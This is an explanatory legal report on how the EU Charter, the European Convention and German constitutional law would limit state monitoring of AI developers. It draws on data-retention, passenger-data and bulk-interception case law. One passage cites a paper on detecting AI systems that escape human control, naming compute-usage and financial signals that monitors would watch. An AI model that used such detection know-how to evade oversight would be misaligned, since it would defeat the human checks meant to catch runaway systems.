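# European human-rights limits on monitoring AI developers

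## What would monitoring AI developers involve, and which European rights protect them?

A state monitors AI developers when it, or someone acting on its behalf, collects information about those who build or train AI models and about their work. A developer can be a company, a university group or a person working alone. Monitoring can range from having a company fill in a form once to intercepting a researcher's messages. In Europe, three bodies of law limit it: the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (the Charter), the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) and the constitutions of individual countries. No European court has yet ruled on monitoring aimed specifically at AI developers, so anyone asking what the law allows has to reason from judgments on other subjects, such as telephone records, intelligence gathering and tax.

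Calls for monitoring come largely from people who think a sufficiently capable AI system could do catastrophic harm, and who want governments to learn of a dangerous project in time to stop it. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and that anyone who holds the files can copy them. Barnett considers it prohibitively difficult to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. On that view, a government has its best chance of stopping a dangerous model before training is complete.

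### Four kinds of monitoring

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with an international ban on certain AI research, from whistleblower channels to polygraphs. Under human-rights law, the technique matters less than what the state learns and about whom, and the proposals fall into four kinds on that basis.

Supervision of companies and models is the most familiar kind of monitoring because other risky industries already have it. One of Scher's examples is an auditor who works full-time inside an AI company, like the resident inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear plant since 1978. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds lighter options, such as mandatory reports on what a model can do. Most of this information concerns machines and business plans, but some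 of it is personal, because an auditor who reads meeting notes and code changes also learns which employee wrote what.

Monitoring could also draw on records from data-centre operators, which rent many developers their compute, the processing power that trains or runs AI. A state could require these operators to identify each customer, known as a know-your-customer check, and to log how much processing power the customer rents and when. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that slip out of human control, lists compute usage patterns and financial anomalies among the signals that a serious monitoring service would want. But such a log would cover every customer, including film studios rendering cartoons and hospitals analysing scans, as well as the one the authorities hope to find.

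Surveillance of communications can start without a suspect. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for patterns of data transfer that might reveal a training run split across many small sites. Such a search may need only traffic and location data, the records of who communicated with whom, when, how and from where. Interception also captures the content of the communications. In bulk interception, an agency starts with no named target, collects large volumes of communications and then searches them.

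Monitoring could also involve vetting or watching individuals who may have broken no rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and the group critical to the most advanced work probably in the hundreds. Those numbers are small enough that states might be able to track a significant fraction of these people. Tracking could include measures like those in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, part of a draft treaty on superintelligence, such as interviewing researchers who used to work on restricted topics and monitoring their employment status and whereabouts.

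Scher concedes that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry little of that risk, but other mechanisms on the list would need extremely careful design.

### Three layers of law and their courts

The Charter became binding on 1 December 2009 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). It binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Not every private business decision gives rise to a Charter claim (*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, 2026). An AI company that chooses to log its engineers' work must comply with labour and data-protection law. If a statute forces the company to keep the log and hand it over, the statute itself can be challenged.

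The Convention binds all 46 states of the Council of Europe, including non-EU states such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway, whether or not a measure involves EU law. National constitutions are the remaining layer. Germany's Basic Law is particularly relevant because the Federal Constitutional Court has reviewed surveillance statutes under it for decades.

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets the Charter, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court) interprets the Convention, and national constitutional or supreme courts interpret their own constitutions. The same measure can come before all of them. *Recalibrating Data Retention in the EU* describes how this happened with the storage of phone and internet records, and criticises the mixture for making clarity hard to achieve.

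An AI developer who objects to a national monitoring law would normally begin in a national court. If the outcome depends on EU law, that court can refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Belgian associations of lawyers and tax consultants took this route in 2020 to challenge a duty to report certain cross-border tax arrangements. Their case (C-623/22) is a useful precedent for reporting duties of any sort. The national court decides the case in line with the Court of Justice's answer, which also binds other national courts facing a similar issue, according to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Combating aggressive tax planning* (2024).

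The Strasbourg Court takes applications directly from people, companies and associations that claim to be victims of a violation. They must first exhaust domestic remedies, and then generally have four months from the final national decision to apply. In Germany, anyone who claims that a public authority has violated their basic rights may bring a constitutional complaint. Other countries have different rules on who may bring a complaint.

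The effect of a successful challenge depends on the court. The German court can void a statute. A Strasbourg judgment requires the losing state to remedy the violation, but the statute stays in force until national authorities change it. The Court of Justice can invalidate an EU act, and national courts must set aside national rules that conflict with EU law. But it cannot strike down the national statutes that implement an invalid EU act, so a developer who wins there may still have to challenge the national law separately. *Recalibrating Data Retention in the EU* reports that after the Court of Justice invalidated the EU's Data Retention Directive in 2014, a number of national courts annulled their own countries' laws and some states made limited amendments, but the wider effect on national rules remained unclear.

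### The rights at stake

The rights that an AI developer would most naturally invoke appear in both European documents, though the Charter splits them more finely.

| Right | Charter | Convention | Monitoring that could engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private life, home and communications | Article 7 | Article 8 | Reading a researcher's messages |
| Protection of personal data | Article 8 | Within Article 8 | Storing the names and usage of computing customers |
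| Expression and information | Article 11 | Article 10 | Official review of a paper before publication |
| Scientific research and academic freedom | Article 13 | Within Article 10 | Compulsory registration of research plans |

Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may give more protection, but not less. The official explanations, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 52*, pair Charter Article 7 with Convention Article 8, and Charter Article 11 with Convention Article 10. They don't list a pair for data protection or scientific research, which arguably gives the Court of Justice more room to develop those rights on its own.

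Article 8 of the Charter requires that personal data be processed fairly, for specified purposes, and on the basis of consent or some other legitimate ground in law. People may see the data about them and have errors corrected, and an independent authority must oversee compliance. The article covers only information about people, so it usually excludes a bare figure for a company's chip use but covers a named customer's usage. *New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law* (2025) notes that the Strasbourg Court treats the monitoring of metadata, and not only of content, as an interference with privacy under Article 8 of the Convention.

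Companies might also invoke the freedom to conduct a business, in Article 16 of the Charter. This freedom has had little effect so far. *Recalibrating Data Retention in the EU* observes that the Court of Justice overlooked it in the data retention cases, despite the burden on the firms that had to store the records.

### The test, applied to a duty to report

A state may limit any of these rights if it can justify doing so. Article 52(1) of the Charter sets the conditions, and Articles 8 and 10 of the Convention contain similar ones. Courts work through them in a fairly settled order.

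Suppose, for example, that a law requires every AI developer who starts a training run above 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations that make up a run) to tell an authority within two weeks who is training, where, and with how much compute. The EU AI Act already contains a similar duty, which the European Commission's *Article 52* sets out. This is a different provision from Article 52 of the Charter.

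An interference is a state act that limits a protected right and therefore needs a justification. In the Belgian tax case, the Court of Justice took a broad view of what limits private life. According to Wahl (2024), in *ECJ Ruled on Reporting Obligations for Aggressive Tax Planning*, the Court reasoned that the reporting duty revealed to the administration the results of design work done in a personal, professional or business setting, and was therefore liable to deter people from doing such work. Planning a training run is comparable design work, so a court could well find that requiring a form about chips is also an interference, if a mild one. It is harder to predict whether the court would also find a limit on expression or research, since the chip-reporting duty forbids no experiment or publication.

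The next requirement is legality, which means the duty must rest on a law that is accessible, precise and protective against arbitrary use. A numerical threshold helps, but the law must also specify how to count compute and when a training run "starts", since small experiments often precede the large run. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final guidance, reports that estimates of training compute must be accurate within a 30% margin of error. A developer close to the threshold needs a rule like this before it faces a fine. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, which applies the similar test in UN human-rights law, warns that ambiguity combined with heavy penalties is more likely to harm rights. However, European judges have tolerated a good deal of vagueness.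 The Belgian challengers objected to terms such as "arrangement" and "intermediary", but the Court of Justice found them precise enough.

The law must also have a legitimate aim. Under the Charter, this must be an objective of general interest recognised by the EU or the protection of other people's rights. Article 8 of the Convention allows only the aims it lists, which include public safety, the prevention of crime and national security. Public safety is the obvious aim for an early-warning duty, while national security is more contested.

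The duty is suitable if it can contribute to the aim. With a register of declared runs, the authority would at least know where large-scale training is going on and could more easily recognise an undeclared run. The developers most worth worrying about will probably never fill in the form, but courts do not require a perfect instrument. The Court of Justice accepted that even the data retention scheme it struck down in 2014 was an appropriate tool against serious crime.

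Necessity is usually the harder test to meet. It requires that no less intrusive measure would serve the aim as well. In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) frame this as a practical question for officials, who can ask whether a less intrusive route to the same intelligence aim is available. Here the state could wait until the developer releases the model, but on Barnett's reasoning that is too late. It could instead ask developers to keep records and produce them on request, which Scher thinks is more palatable than resident auditors, but an authority cannot request the records of a run it doesn't know about. The duty as drafted therefore looks necessary. Demanding the home address of every engineer on the project would not be, because the authority can reach the run through the company.

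The last test is proportionality in the strict sense, which weighs what the measure achieves against the harm it does to rights. In the tax case, the Court of Justice held that the interference did not outweigh the public interest in combating aggressive tax planning. An AI developer could reply that tax avoidance is a documented problem, whereas catastrophe from AI is a forecast. That would be a strong objection to interception but a weaker one to a short form, which interferes much less with rights. The measure would be harder to justify if the legislature lowered the threshold far enough to cover a doctoral student's experiments, or published the reports where competitors could read them.

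The tax rules also show that a reporting system can be lawful in general but unlawful for one profession. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the state could not require lawyers under professional privilege to notify other advisers of those advisers' duty to report. In 2024 it declined to extend this protection to advisers who were not lawyers. AI researchers would need a separate argument, most likely based on Article 13.

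Article 52(1) also requires every limitation to respect the essence of the right, meaning the core without which the right would exist in name only. This idea goes back to the German Basic Law of 1949. A measure that violates the essence is unlawful however important its purpose, even if that purpose is national security, so a court can examine this point before it turns to proportionality.

The Court of Justice first struck down an EU measure on this ground in *Schrems* (2015), a case about transfers of personal data to the United States. The measure compromised the essence of private life because it allowed American authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications. It also compromised the essence of the right to judicial protection because it offered people no legal means to see, correct or erase their data. The Court found that compulsory storage of everyone's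 traffic and location data did not compromise the essence of private life, because it did not cover the content of communications, but that it failed the necessity test.

Both the depth and the breadth of an intrusion matter, then, and requiring a report on a training run intrudes little in either respect. The authority learns a few facts about a project, while the developer's correspondence stays private and the developer can still go to court. But where the Charter applies, the reasoning in *Schrems* suggests that no evidence of danger, however strong, could justify generalised access to what AI researchers write to one another.

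## Why did the Court of Justice strike down general data retention, and what did it leave standing?

The Court of Justice has had much more difficulty with records about messages than with the messages themselves. Since 2014 it has decided many cases on laws that make phone and internet companies store their customers' traffic and location data for the authorities. These cases are the nearest precedents for any plan to find AI developers by collecting data about everybody, such as Barnett's idea that internet providers could look for the data-transfer patterns of a distributed training run.

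General and indiscriminate retention is a duty to store the data of all users, whether or not anything links them to a threat. The Court has rejected it for fighting crime but accepted it against serious threats to national security. The Court has also accepted general storage of some less revealing data for ordinary policing, and the range of such data has been growing.

### A directive that covered everyone

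The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 required phone and internet providers to keep all traffic and location data for between six months and two years, so that police could use it against serious crime. The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland challenged the directive in the Irish courts, and more than 11,000 people challenged it in Austria. The Court struck it down in April 2014, in the *Digital Rights Ireland* judgment.

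The Court struck down the directive because it went further than necessary. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, identifies three gaps. First, the duty to retain data had no limit of time, place or person, so it covered people with no connection to any crime, including those whose communications are protected by professional secrecy. Second, the directive set no common threshold for "serious crime" and did not require independent approval for access to the data. Third, it gave no objective criteria for choosing a retention period between six and 24 months, or for treating some kinds of data differently. The Court also objected that the directive did not require companies to keep the data inside the EU or protect it well enough against theft and misuse.

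A government could read this list to mean either that the directive was a sound idea with poor safeguards, so the Court would accept a better-drafted law, or that storing everyone's data was itself the problem. Most governments preferred the first reading, which was more convenient, and kept their national laws.

### Why storage counts even if nobody looks

The Court treats storage and access as two separate interferences, and the state must justify each. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), two digital-rights campaigners, stress in their commentary *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet* that under this case law storage is an interference whether or not anyone ever consults the data. Defenders of retention have often argued that the law should concentrate on access, because a record harms nobody until an official reads it.

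A duty to retain traffic data takes away a protection that users already have, because the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 normally requires providers to erase or anonymise the data once they no longer need them. The data are also revealing. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool*, a collection by the European Digital Rights network, compares them to the outside of an envelope, but a year of these data shows where someone lives, whom they see and which doctor they call. A large store of data can also leak, or a later government can find new uses for it.

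The Court has also given weight to how people behave when they know that their phone records are being stored. For example, an engineer at an AI company who is thinking of calling a journalist about a safety problem may decide not to call. The storage has then limited both private life and free expression, even if no official ever looks at the records.

### Better safeguards were not enough

The day after the 2014 judgment, the telecoms company Tele2 told the Swedish regulator that it would stop storing data. Swedish law required companies to store data for six months, and the regulator ordered Tele2 to resume. Meanwhile, British claimants, including the politician Tom Watson, were challenging a law that let ministers require storage for up to 12 months. The Court decided both disputes together in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016).

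After the 2006 directive was struck down, the ePrivacy Directive still applied. It lets states depart from the confidentiality of communications for listed purposes, and the Court held that national retention laws fall under that exception and therefore under the Charter. A law that requires storage of everyone's traffic and location data makes the exception the rule, so the Court held that fighting crime, even serious crime, could not justify it. In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, a 2022 judgment on Irish law, the Court held that strict limits on access cannot make an otherwise unlawful general storage duty lawful.

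*Tele2* also set conditions for access to retained data. Police may normally seek only the data of people they suspect of involvement in a serious crime. A court or an independent administrative body must approve the request beforehand, and the authorities must tell the person once doing so no longer endangers the investigation.

Two years later, in *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), the Court ruled that the more serious an interference with privacy is, the more important its purpose must be. Spanish police investigating the theft of a phone wanted the names and addresses of the people registered to any SIM cards used in it over 12 days. This information would not show whom the user had called or where the user had been, so the Court found the interference slight enough that investigating ordinary crime could justify it.

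### What national security changed

France and Belgium, which had both suffered terrorist attacks, required providers to store data for a year. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), they argued that the Court's earlier judgments had ignored the state's duty to protect its people. The Court held that the ePrivacy Directive applies to such requirements even when their purpose is national security, but it accepted that national security can justify more than its earlier judgments had allowed.

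A state may order general retention of traffic and location data if it faces a serious, genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, although the state can renew it if the threat persists. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order effectively, and general retention must not become systematic. Whether a danger from AI could justify such an order depends on the meaning of "national security", which the Court has defined narrowly.

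According to Berthélémy and Lund, retention under the national-security exception has become effectively permanent in France and Denmark. Mildebrath and González Vidal likewise write that France still defends broad retention by citing a persistent terrorist threat. A state that could show a lasting danger from AI might make the same argument, unless the Court begins to enforce the exception's time limit more strictly.

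The 2020 judgment also covered automated analysis, in which a provider runs software over everyone's traffic and location data to pick out suspicious patterns. Barnett's proposal would probably work this way. The Court allows such analysis only against an equally serious threat to national security. The search patterns must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person must re-examine every match before the authorities act against anyone. The Court limited real-time collection of an individual's data further, to people reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism.

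### Targeting and freezing

For fighting serious crime, the Court has allowed targeted retention, in which a law uses objective criteria to limit whose data providers keep. The law can target people the authorities have identified as a threat, places with a high rate of serious crime, or strategic sites such as airports and railway stations. By analogy, a legislature might try to add the areas around very large data centres. It would need objective evidence that serious crime was likely there, and the presence of computer chips alone would hardly be enough.

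Police forces dislike targeted retention. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that Estonia calls the targeting criteria impractical and inadequate for law enforcement. The objection is understandable, since investigators seldom know in advance where a crime will happen. Belgium adopted geographical criteria in 2022, but Berthélémy and Lund object that they cover almost the entire country. The Belgian Constitutional Court accepted most of that law in 2024 and did not refer the geographical rules to the Court of Justice, which has therefore yet to say how large an area can be before retention there no longer counts as targeted.

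Freezing, which the Court calls expedited retention and campaigners call "quick freeze", lets an authority that suspects a serious crime order a provider not to delete relevant data. Providers always hold some recent data for billing or to keep their networks running. The order can cover people other than the suspect, such as the victim or people near the scene, as long as objective criteria connect them to the investigation. It must run for a specified period, and a court must be able to review it. Authorities need a separate justification to read the frozen data.

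Freezing does not work if the provider has already deleted the data. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a 2025 report in which the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust warn that providers routinely delete traffic data before requests arrive. If the authorities learn of a secret AI training run only months after it has ended, a freezing order will recover little. But if they get an early tip, they may be able to preserve the records they need without retaining anyone else's.

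### Who may open the store

The Estonian case *Prokuratuur* (2021) concerned a woman convicted of several thefts, some of very small sums, partly on the basis of her phone records. Estonian law required providers to keep such records for a year, and the public prosecutor had authorised the police to obtain them. The Court held that the police may access data that reveal a person's private life only in cases of serious crime, even if they ask for data from only a short period. It also held that the prosecutor could not authorise access, because the reviewer must be a neutral third party, and a prosecutor who directs the investigation and may later bring the case to trial is a party to the matter.

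In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, a man convicted of murder challenged the Irish law behind the phone evidence against him. The law required telephone data to be stored for two years and internet data for one, and it let a senior police officer approve access. The Court rejected this system of approval because a police officer is no more neutral than a prosecutor. It also refused to treat exceptionally serious crimes, such as murder, as threats to national security. It left the admissibility of the evidence to Irish law.

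The Irish judgment also bars police investigating a serious crime from accessing data that the state ordered providers to store for national security. Access must serve the purpose that justified the storage or a more important one. Suppose that a state lawfully ordered providers to store everyone's traffic data for a few months because of a threat from an AI project. Its police could not use the data to investigate fraud or to find a researcher who had broken the terms of a licence. An AI regulator that investigates developers probably could not approve its own requests for the data.

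A legislature cannot escape these limits just by calling an offence serious. In *Procura di Bolzano* (2024), which arose from the theft of two mobile phones in Italy, the Court held that member states may define serious crime but may not distort the concept. The judge who reviews a request for access must be able to refuse it if the offence is plainly not serious in the circumstances. If a country made it a crime to train a large model without permission, the length of the prison term in the statute would not alone determine whether the offence was serious.

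### Weeks instead of months

Germany tried to preserve general retention by keeping the storage periods short. Its 2015 law required providers to store location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten weeks. It excluded the content of communications, the websites people visited and data from email services. Two internet providers, SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland, sued, and in September 2022 the Court ruled against this law as well.

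The Court based its decision in *SpaceNet* on how much the retained data revealed when combined. Four weeks of location data show where people sleep, work and go every Sunday morning. Together with ten weeks of call and connection records, they allow precise conclusions about the private life of nearly everyone in the country. The Court did not think the shorter retention period reduced this intrusion enough. Germany's safeguards on access could not justify the retention, because retaining data and accessing it are separate interferences with people's rights.

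### The Hadopi exception

In 2020, the Court set a stricter rule for IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, than it applies today. An IP address reveals little on its own, but anyone who can match it with the sites visited through that connection can reconstruct what a person reads. The Court therefore allowed general storage of the source addresses of communications only to fight serious crime, prevent serious threats to public security or protect national security.

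Hadopi, a French agency created to combat online piracy, relied on such data to pursue a much less serious offence. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) explains that rights holders report the IP addresses of people who share copyrighted files, and the agency sends internet providers several million automated requests a year for the names behind those addresses. Subscribers get two warnings, and a third detection can lead to prosecution. French law required providers to keep the necessary records for a year. Under the 2020 ruling, file sharing was not serious enough to justify that requirement.

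The Court let the scheme stand in *La Quadrature du Net II* (2024), a rare decision by the full court. It held that general storage of IP addresses need not be a serious interference if the law requires a "genuinely watertight separation" between them and other kinds of data. The provider's system must let an authority enter an address and a time and get back a name, without letting anyone combine the stored addresses with other records to build a profile. If the separation holds, a state may store everyone's addresses to fight crime in general.

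The Court's main reason was that the IP address may be the only way to find someone who commits an offence entirely online, and the judges did not want privacy rules to make prosecution impossible or excessively difficult. They also relaxed the rules on prior review. The agency can send its warnings without one, but it needs one at the third stage, when it could link a named person to several works and draw conclusions about that person's tastes or beliefs, and software alone cannot carry out that review.

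EDRi doubts that providers currently keep their data in the way the Court described, and fears that governments will use the permission without meeting the condition. It also points out that investigators now have a reason to call an intrusion minor, because they then don't need a judge's approval. Both worries seem reasonable. The judgment could nonetheless help a state trace who had put the files of a prohibited AI model online, since that offence also leaves few traces other than an IP address.

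### The scale that resulted

The table summarises the law after these judgments and draws mainly on the annex to Mildebrath and González Vidal's briefing. A more important purpose can justify any measure that a less important one can, so national security would justify every measure listed.

| Data and measure | Least important purpose that can justify it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data of everyone, stored | A genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security | Limited but renewable period; effective review; not systematic |
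| Traffic and location data of everyone, analysed by software | The same | Reliable and non-discriminatory patterns; a human check of each match |
| Traffic and location data of an individual, collected in real time | Preventing terrorism | Reasonable suspicion; prior review by a court or independent body |
| Traffic and location data, targeted storage | Serious crime or a serious threat to public security | Objective limits by person, place or similar criteria; strictly necessary period |
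| Traffic and location data, frozen after a suspicion | Serious crime | A connection to the investigation; specified period; judicial review |
| Source IP addresses of everyone, stored without watertight separation | Serious crime or a serious threat to public security | Strictly necessary period; safeguards against abuse |
| Source IP addresses of everyone, stored with watertight separation | Crime in general | Strictly necessary period; regular review of the separation |
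| Names and contact details of subscribers, stored | Crime in general | Safeguards against abuse; no fixed time limit required |

The scale ranks data by how much they reveal about a person's life, and it doesn't treat AI developers as a special category. These rules also grew out of a directive on electronic communications. A log of rented computing power could belong near the bottom of the scale, with subscriber names, or near the top, depending on what the log would contain.

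### The air-passenger scheme that survived

In 2022 the Court upheld another general scheme, but narrowed it greatly. A 2016 directive requires airlines to send a national unit the booking data of every passenger flying into or out of the EU, including names, contact details, payment information and itinerary. States can extend the duty to flights within the EU. Before the flight lands or departs, the unit automatically checks passengers against databases and pre-set criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The directive provided for the data to be stored for five years, with names masked after six months.

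*Ligue des droits humains* is named after the Belgian human-rights organisation that challenged the scheme. The Court considered the interference serious because the scheme systematically checks everyone on these flights, whether or not they are suspected of anything. But it did not annul the directive. EU judges interpret a measure in a way that keeps it valid where they can, and here they read enough limits into the directive to uphold it.

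States may use passenger data only against terrorism and against serious crime that has an objective link to air travel. They may cover all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. Otherwise they must select particular routes, airports or travel patterns. The Court accepted that states may store every passenger's data for six months. For the rest of the five-year retention period, they may keep only the data of passengers about whom there is objective evidence of a risk.

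The Court also barred self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, or the criteria and their weighting, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that the directive requires criteria set in advance, which these systems do not have. It added that such systems can be so opaque that nobody can explain why they flagged a particular passenger, which prevents that passenger from effectively challenging the result in court.

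Even the permitted systems made many mistakes. The Court cited figures showing that in 2018 and 2019, human review found at least five of every six people flagged by the automated check to be false positives. This is expected when software searches for a few offenders among millions of innocent travellers, because even a small error rate produces more false matches than there are offenders to find. The Court considered that the errors made the system less suitable for its purpose but not unsuitable, provided that a person examined each match before the authorities acted on it.

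The ruling is encouraging for a state that wants to screen all large customers of data centres, because it shows that the Court can accept checks on a whole group without individual suspicion. But the comparison is limited, because people cross the EU's external border at a known time and place where the state already checks them, and a booking reveals less than months of someone's communications. Any such screening would still need fixed criteria, human review and early deletion of data on people who raised no concern. If the Court applied its view of self-learning systems here, the authorities also could not let such a system set its own criteria for identifying suspicious AI projects.

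### Szpunar's proposal to extend watertight separation

The distinction between IP addresses and other traffic data may not last. Belgium's 2022 law, its third attempt at data retention after courts annulled the first two, is now before the Court of Justice in *Académie Fiscale* (C-661/24). The case concerns rules under which providers store certain traffic and location data to combat fraud, malicious use of networks and security breaches. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 September 2026. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges deliberate.

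*Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on Szpunar's opinion, summarises his argument. In the Hadopi case, the Court made the seriousness of an interference depend partly on how providers store the data. Szpunar sees no reason to limit this idea to IP addresses or online offences. He would allow general and indiscriminate retention of all traffic and location data for any purpose in the ePrivacy Directive, including fighting crime. Providers would have to keep the different categories of data strictly apart for the whole storage period, so that nobody could combine them to draw precise conclusions about users' private lives. They would also have to limit storage to what is strictly necessary.

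The Belgian law would fail even this test. It covers a very broad range of data without requiring real separation of the data, and it sometimes lets providers decide which data they need and whether to store it longer. Szpunar would therefore find it disproportionate. He would also deny national courts the power to keep such a law in force temporarily, since only the Court of Justice can limit the temporal effects of its rulings.

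Part of Szpunar's case is that the present system works badly. As Berthélémy and Lund recount the opinion, providers now have to maintain several overlapping sets of data, one for each purpose, and each additional set adds to the risk of a breach. Governments have also resisted the case law for a decade. Szpunar thinks a single rule would be simpler, and a rule that states might obey has some merit.

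Berthélémy, who works for EDRi, and Lund, of its Danish member IT-Pol, agree that the law has become too complicated, but they blame the exceptions. They argue that the Court began with a clear prohibition and then weakened it step by step to accommodate governments that refused to comply. In their view, Szpunar would simplify the law by lowering the standard, when the Court could equally return to its 2014 rule. They also accuse him of caring more about implementation than about fundamental rights, and point out that storing data interferes with those rights whatever happens to the data later. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had taken a similar position in November 2024. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, it said that the Hadopi reasoning could not justify wider storage of other revealing data, such as traffic and location data.

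Szpunar's proposal may be difficult to apply to location data. An IP address separated from all other data is just a number, but a month of one phone's movements is revealing on its own, because the place where the phone spends every night usually identifies its owner. *SpaceNet* rests on much the same observation. Location data would fail Szpunar's own condition that nobody be able to draw precise conclusions, unless providers separated it much further than in the Hadopi case, for example by splitting up the movements of a single phone.

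The opinion does not bind the judges, who had yet to rule when Berthélémy and Lund published their reply on 20 November 2026. But Szpunar also advised the Court in the Hadopi case, and the Court largely followed him. If it follows him again, a state could store everyone's communications records without proving a threat to national security. That would remove the largest legal obstacle to searching those records for signs of AI development, though the rules on access would remain.

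### What Brussels and Berlin are planning

The European Commission wants a new EU law to replace the 2006 directive. In a June 2025 roadmap on police access to data, the Commission promised an impact assessment (European Commission, 2025), and it held a public consultation from 20 June to 12 September. It planned to finish the assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and suggested that a proposal could follow by the end of June. But in July the European Parliament's research service reported that the results had still not appeared (EPRS, 2026), and in November Berthélémy and Lund still referred to the Commission's "plans".

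The expert group that advised the Commission recommended a data retention duty for any kind of service provider that could supply electronic evidence, not just phone companies. As worded, this could include firms that rent out computing power. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reports that some member states want any EU retention period to be a minimum that they can exceed. Such a clause seems unlikely to survive, because the Court requires every retention period to be no longer than strictly necessary.

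The German cabinet adopted a bill on 22 April 2026, and the government sent it to the Bundestag in June as *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). It would require internet access providers to keep records for three months of which customer had which IP address. The government argues that an IP address is often the only lead investigators have, yet providers now keep these records for a few days at most. Three months is longer than the periods the Court rejected in *SpaceNet*, but the bill covers much less revealing data, and the Court gives that more weight.

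Bitkom's *RegE IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), a statement by the German digital industry's association, broadly welcomes the bill and regards the three-month cap as compatible with the Court's requirements. The Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026) records sharp disagreement among legal experts at a parliamentary hearing on 7 October. Much of the dispute concerns the length of the storage period. *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a press release against the bill from the Piratenpartei, a small digital-rights party, cites a federal police analysis of about 66,000 suspected cases involving images of child abuse. Storage for 14 days would have let investigators trace about 85% of them to a connection, and 26 days about 90%. For these offences, the remaining two months could therefore add ten percentage points at most. The police and the government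 reply that the figures do not simply carry over to other crimes. That may be true, but a government that has to show strict necessity needs figures for those crimes too.

The bill's rules on access could cause more trouble. According to the Piratenpartei, the bill lets the authorities ask for the name behind an IP address on an initial suspicion of any offence, without a judge's approval. Under the Hadopi judgment, this can be lawful only if the separation of the data is watertight and the name does not expose the person's private life in the context of the investigation.

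The bill would also introduce freezing orders for other traffic data. A prosecutor could order a provider to preserve the data of people connected with an offence or its location for up to three months, and a court could extend the order by up to three more. Investigators would have to meet the stricter conditions for collecting traffic data before reading any of it. The bill would allow freezing orders for some lesser offences committed by phone or online, but the Court has approved freezing only for serious crime and national security. The bill was still before the Bundestag on 16 November 2026.

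## When does the Strasbourg Court allow bulk interception?

Bulk interception goes further than data retention, because an intelligence service copies the traffic, usually from cables that cross borders, and obtains the content of messages as well as the records about them. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has nevertheless been more lenient about it than the Luxembourg Court has been about retention. The leading judgment, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), allows a state to intercept in bulk, without suspecting anyone in particular, to protect national security and other essential national interests against serious external threats, provided that national law contains enough safeguards against abuse.

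The Court does not require an intelligence service to have a suspect before it intercepts communications in bulk. This matters a great deal in the search for a secret AI project abroad, because the service would seldom know at the start whose messages to read.

### The rules for tapping one person

The Court is stricter when the state targets specific people than when it intercepts in bulk. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a Russian editor complained about a system that gave the security services direct access to mobile phone traffic. The Court let him challenge the law itself, although he could not show that anyone had listened to his calls, and it found a violation of Article 8 of the Convention.

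Under *Zakharov*, the body that authorises an interception must be able to verify a reasonable suspicion against the person concerned. The suspicion must rest on facts that point to a crime, or to other conduct for which the law permits surveillance, such as endangering national security. The body must be independent of the executive, and the Court considers a judge the best guarantee of that. The order must also identify a person or a single set of premises. The Court criticised Russian courts for sometimes permitting the interception of all calls in an area where a crime had taken place.

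National law must also contain six minimum safeguards. It must define the offences that can lead to interception and the categories of people whose communications the state may intercept, and limit how long interception lasts. It must set out how officials examine, use and store the material, what precautions they take when passing it on, and when they must destroy it.

### Why bulk interception got a different test

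The British case began in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about American and British surveillance. Journalists, charities and campaign groups believed that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had probably intercepted their messages. The Grand Chamber, the Court's 17-judge panel for its most important cases, ruled on their complaint in 2021.

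About 100,000 channels, known as bearers, carry the world's internet traffic, mostly through undersea cables. GCHQ tapped a very small percentage of them. One system compared the traffic on those bearers with a list of selectors, which are search terms such as a known target's email address, and discarded whatever did not match. A second system ran complex queries on an even smaller number of bearers and indexed the results. Analysts could open only the indexed items.

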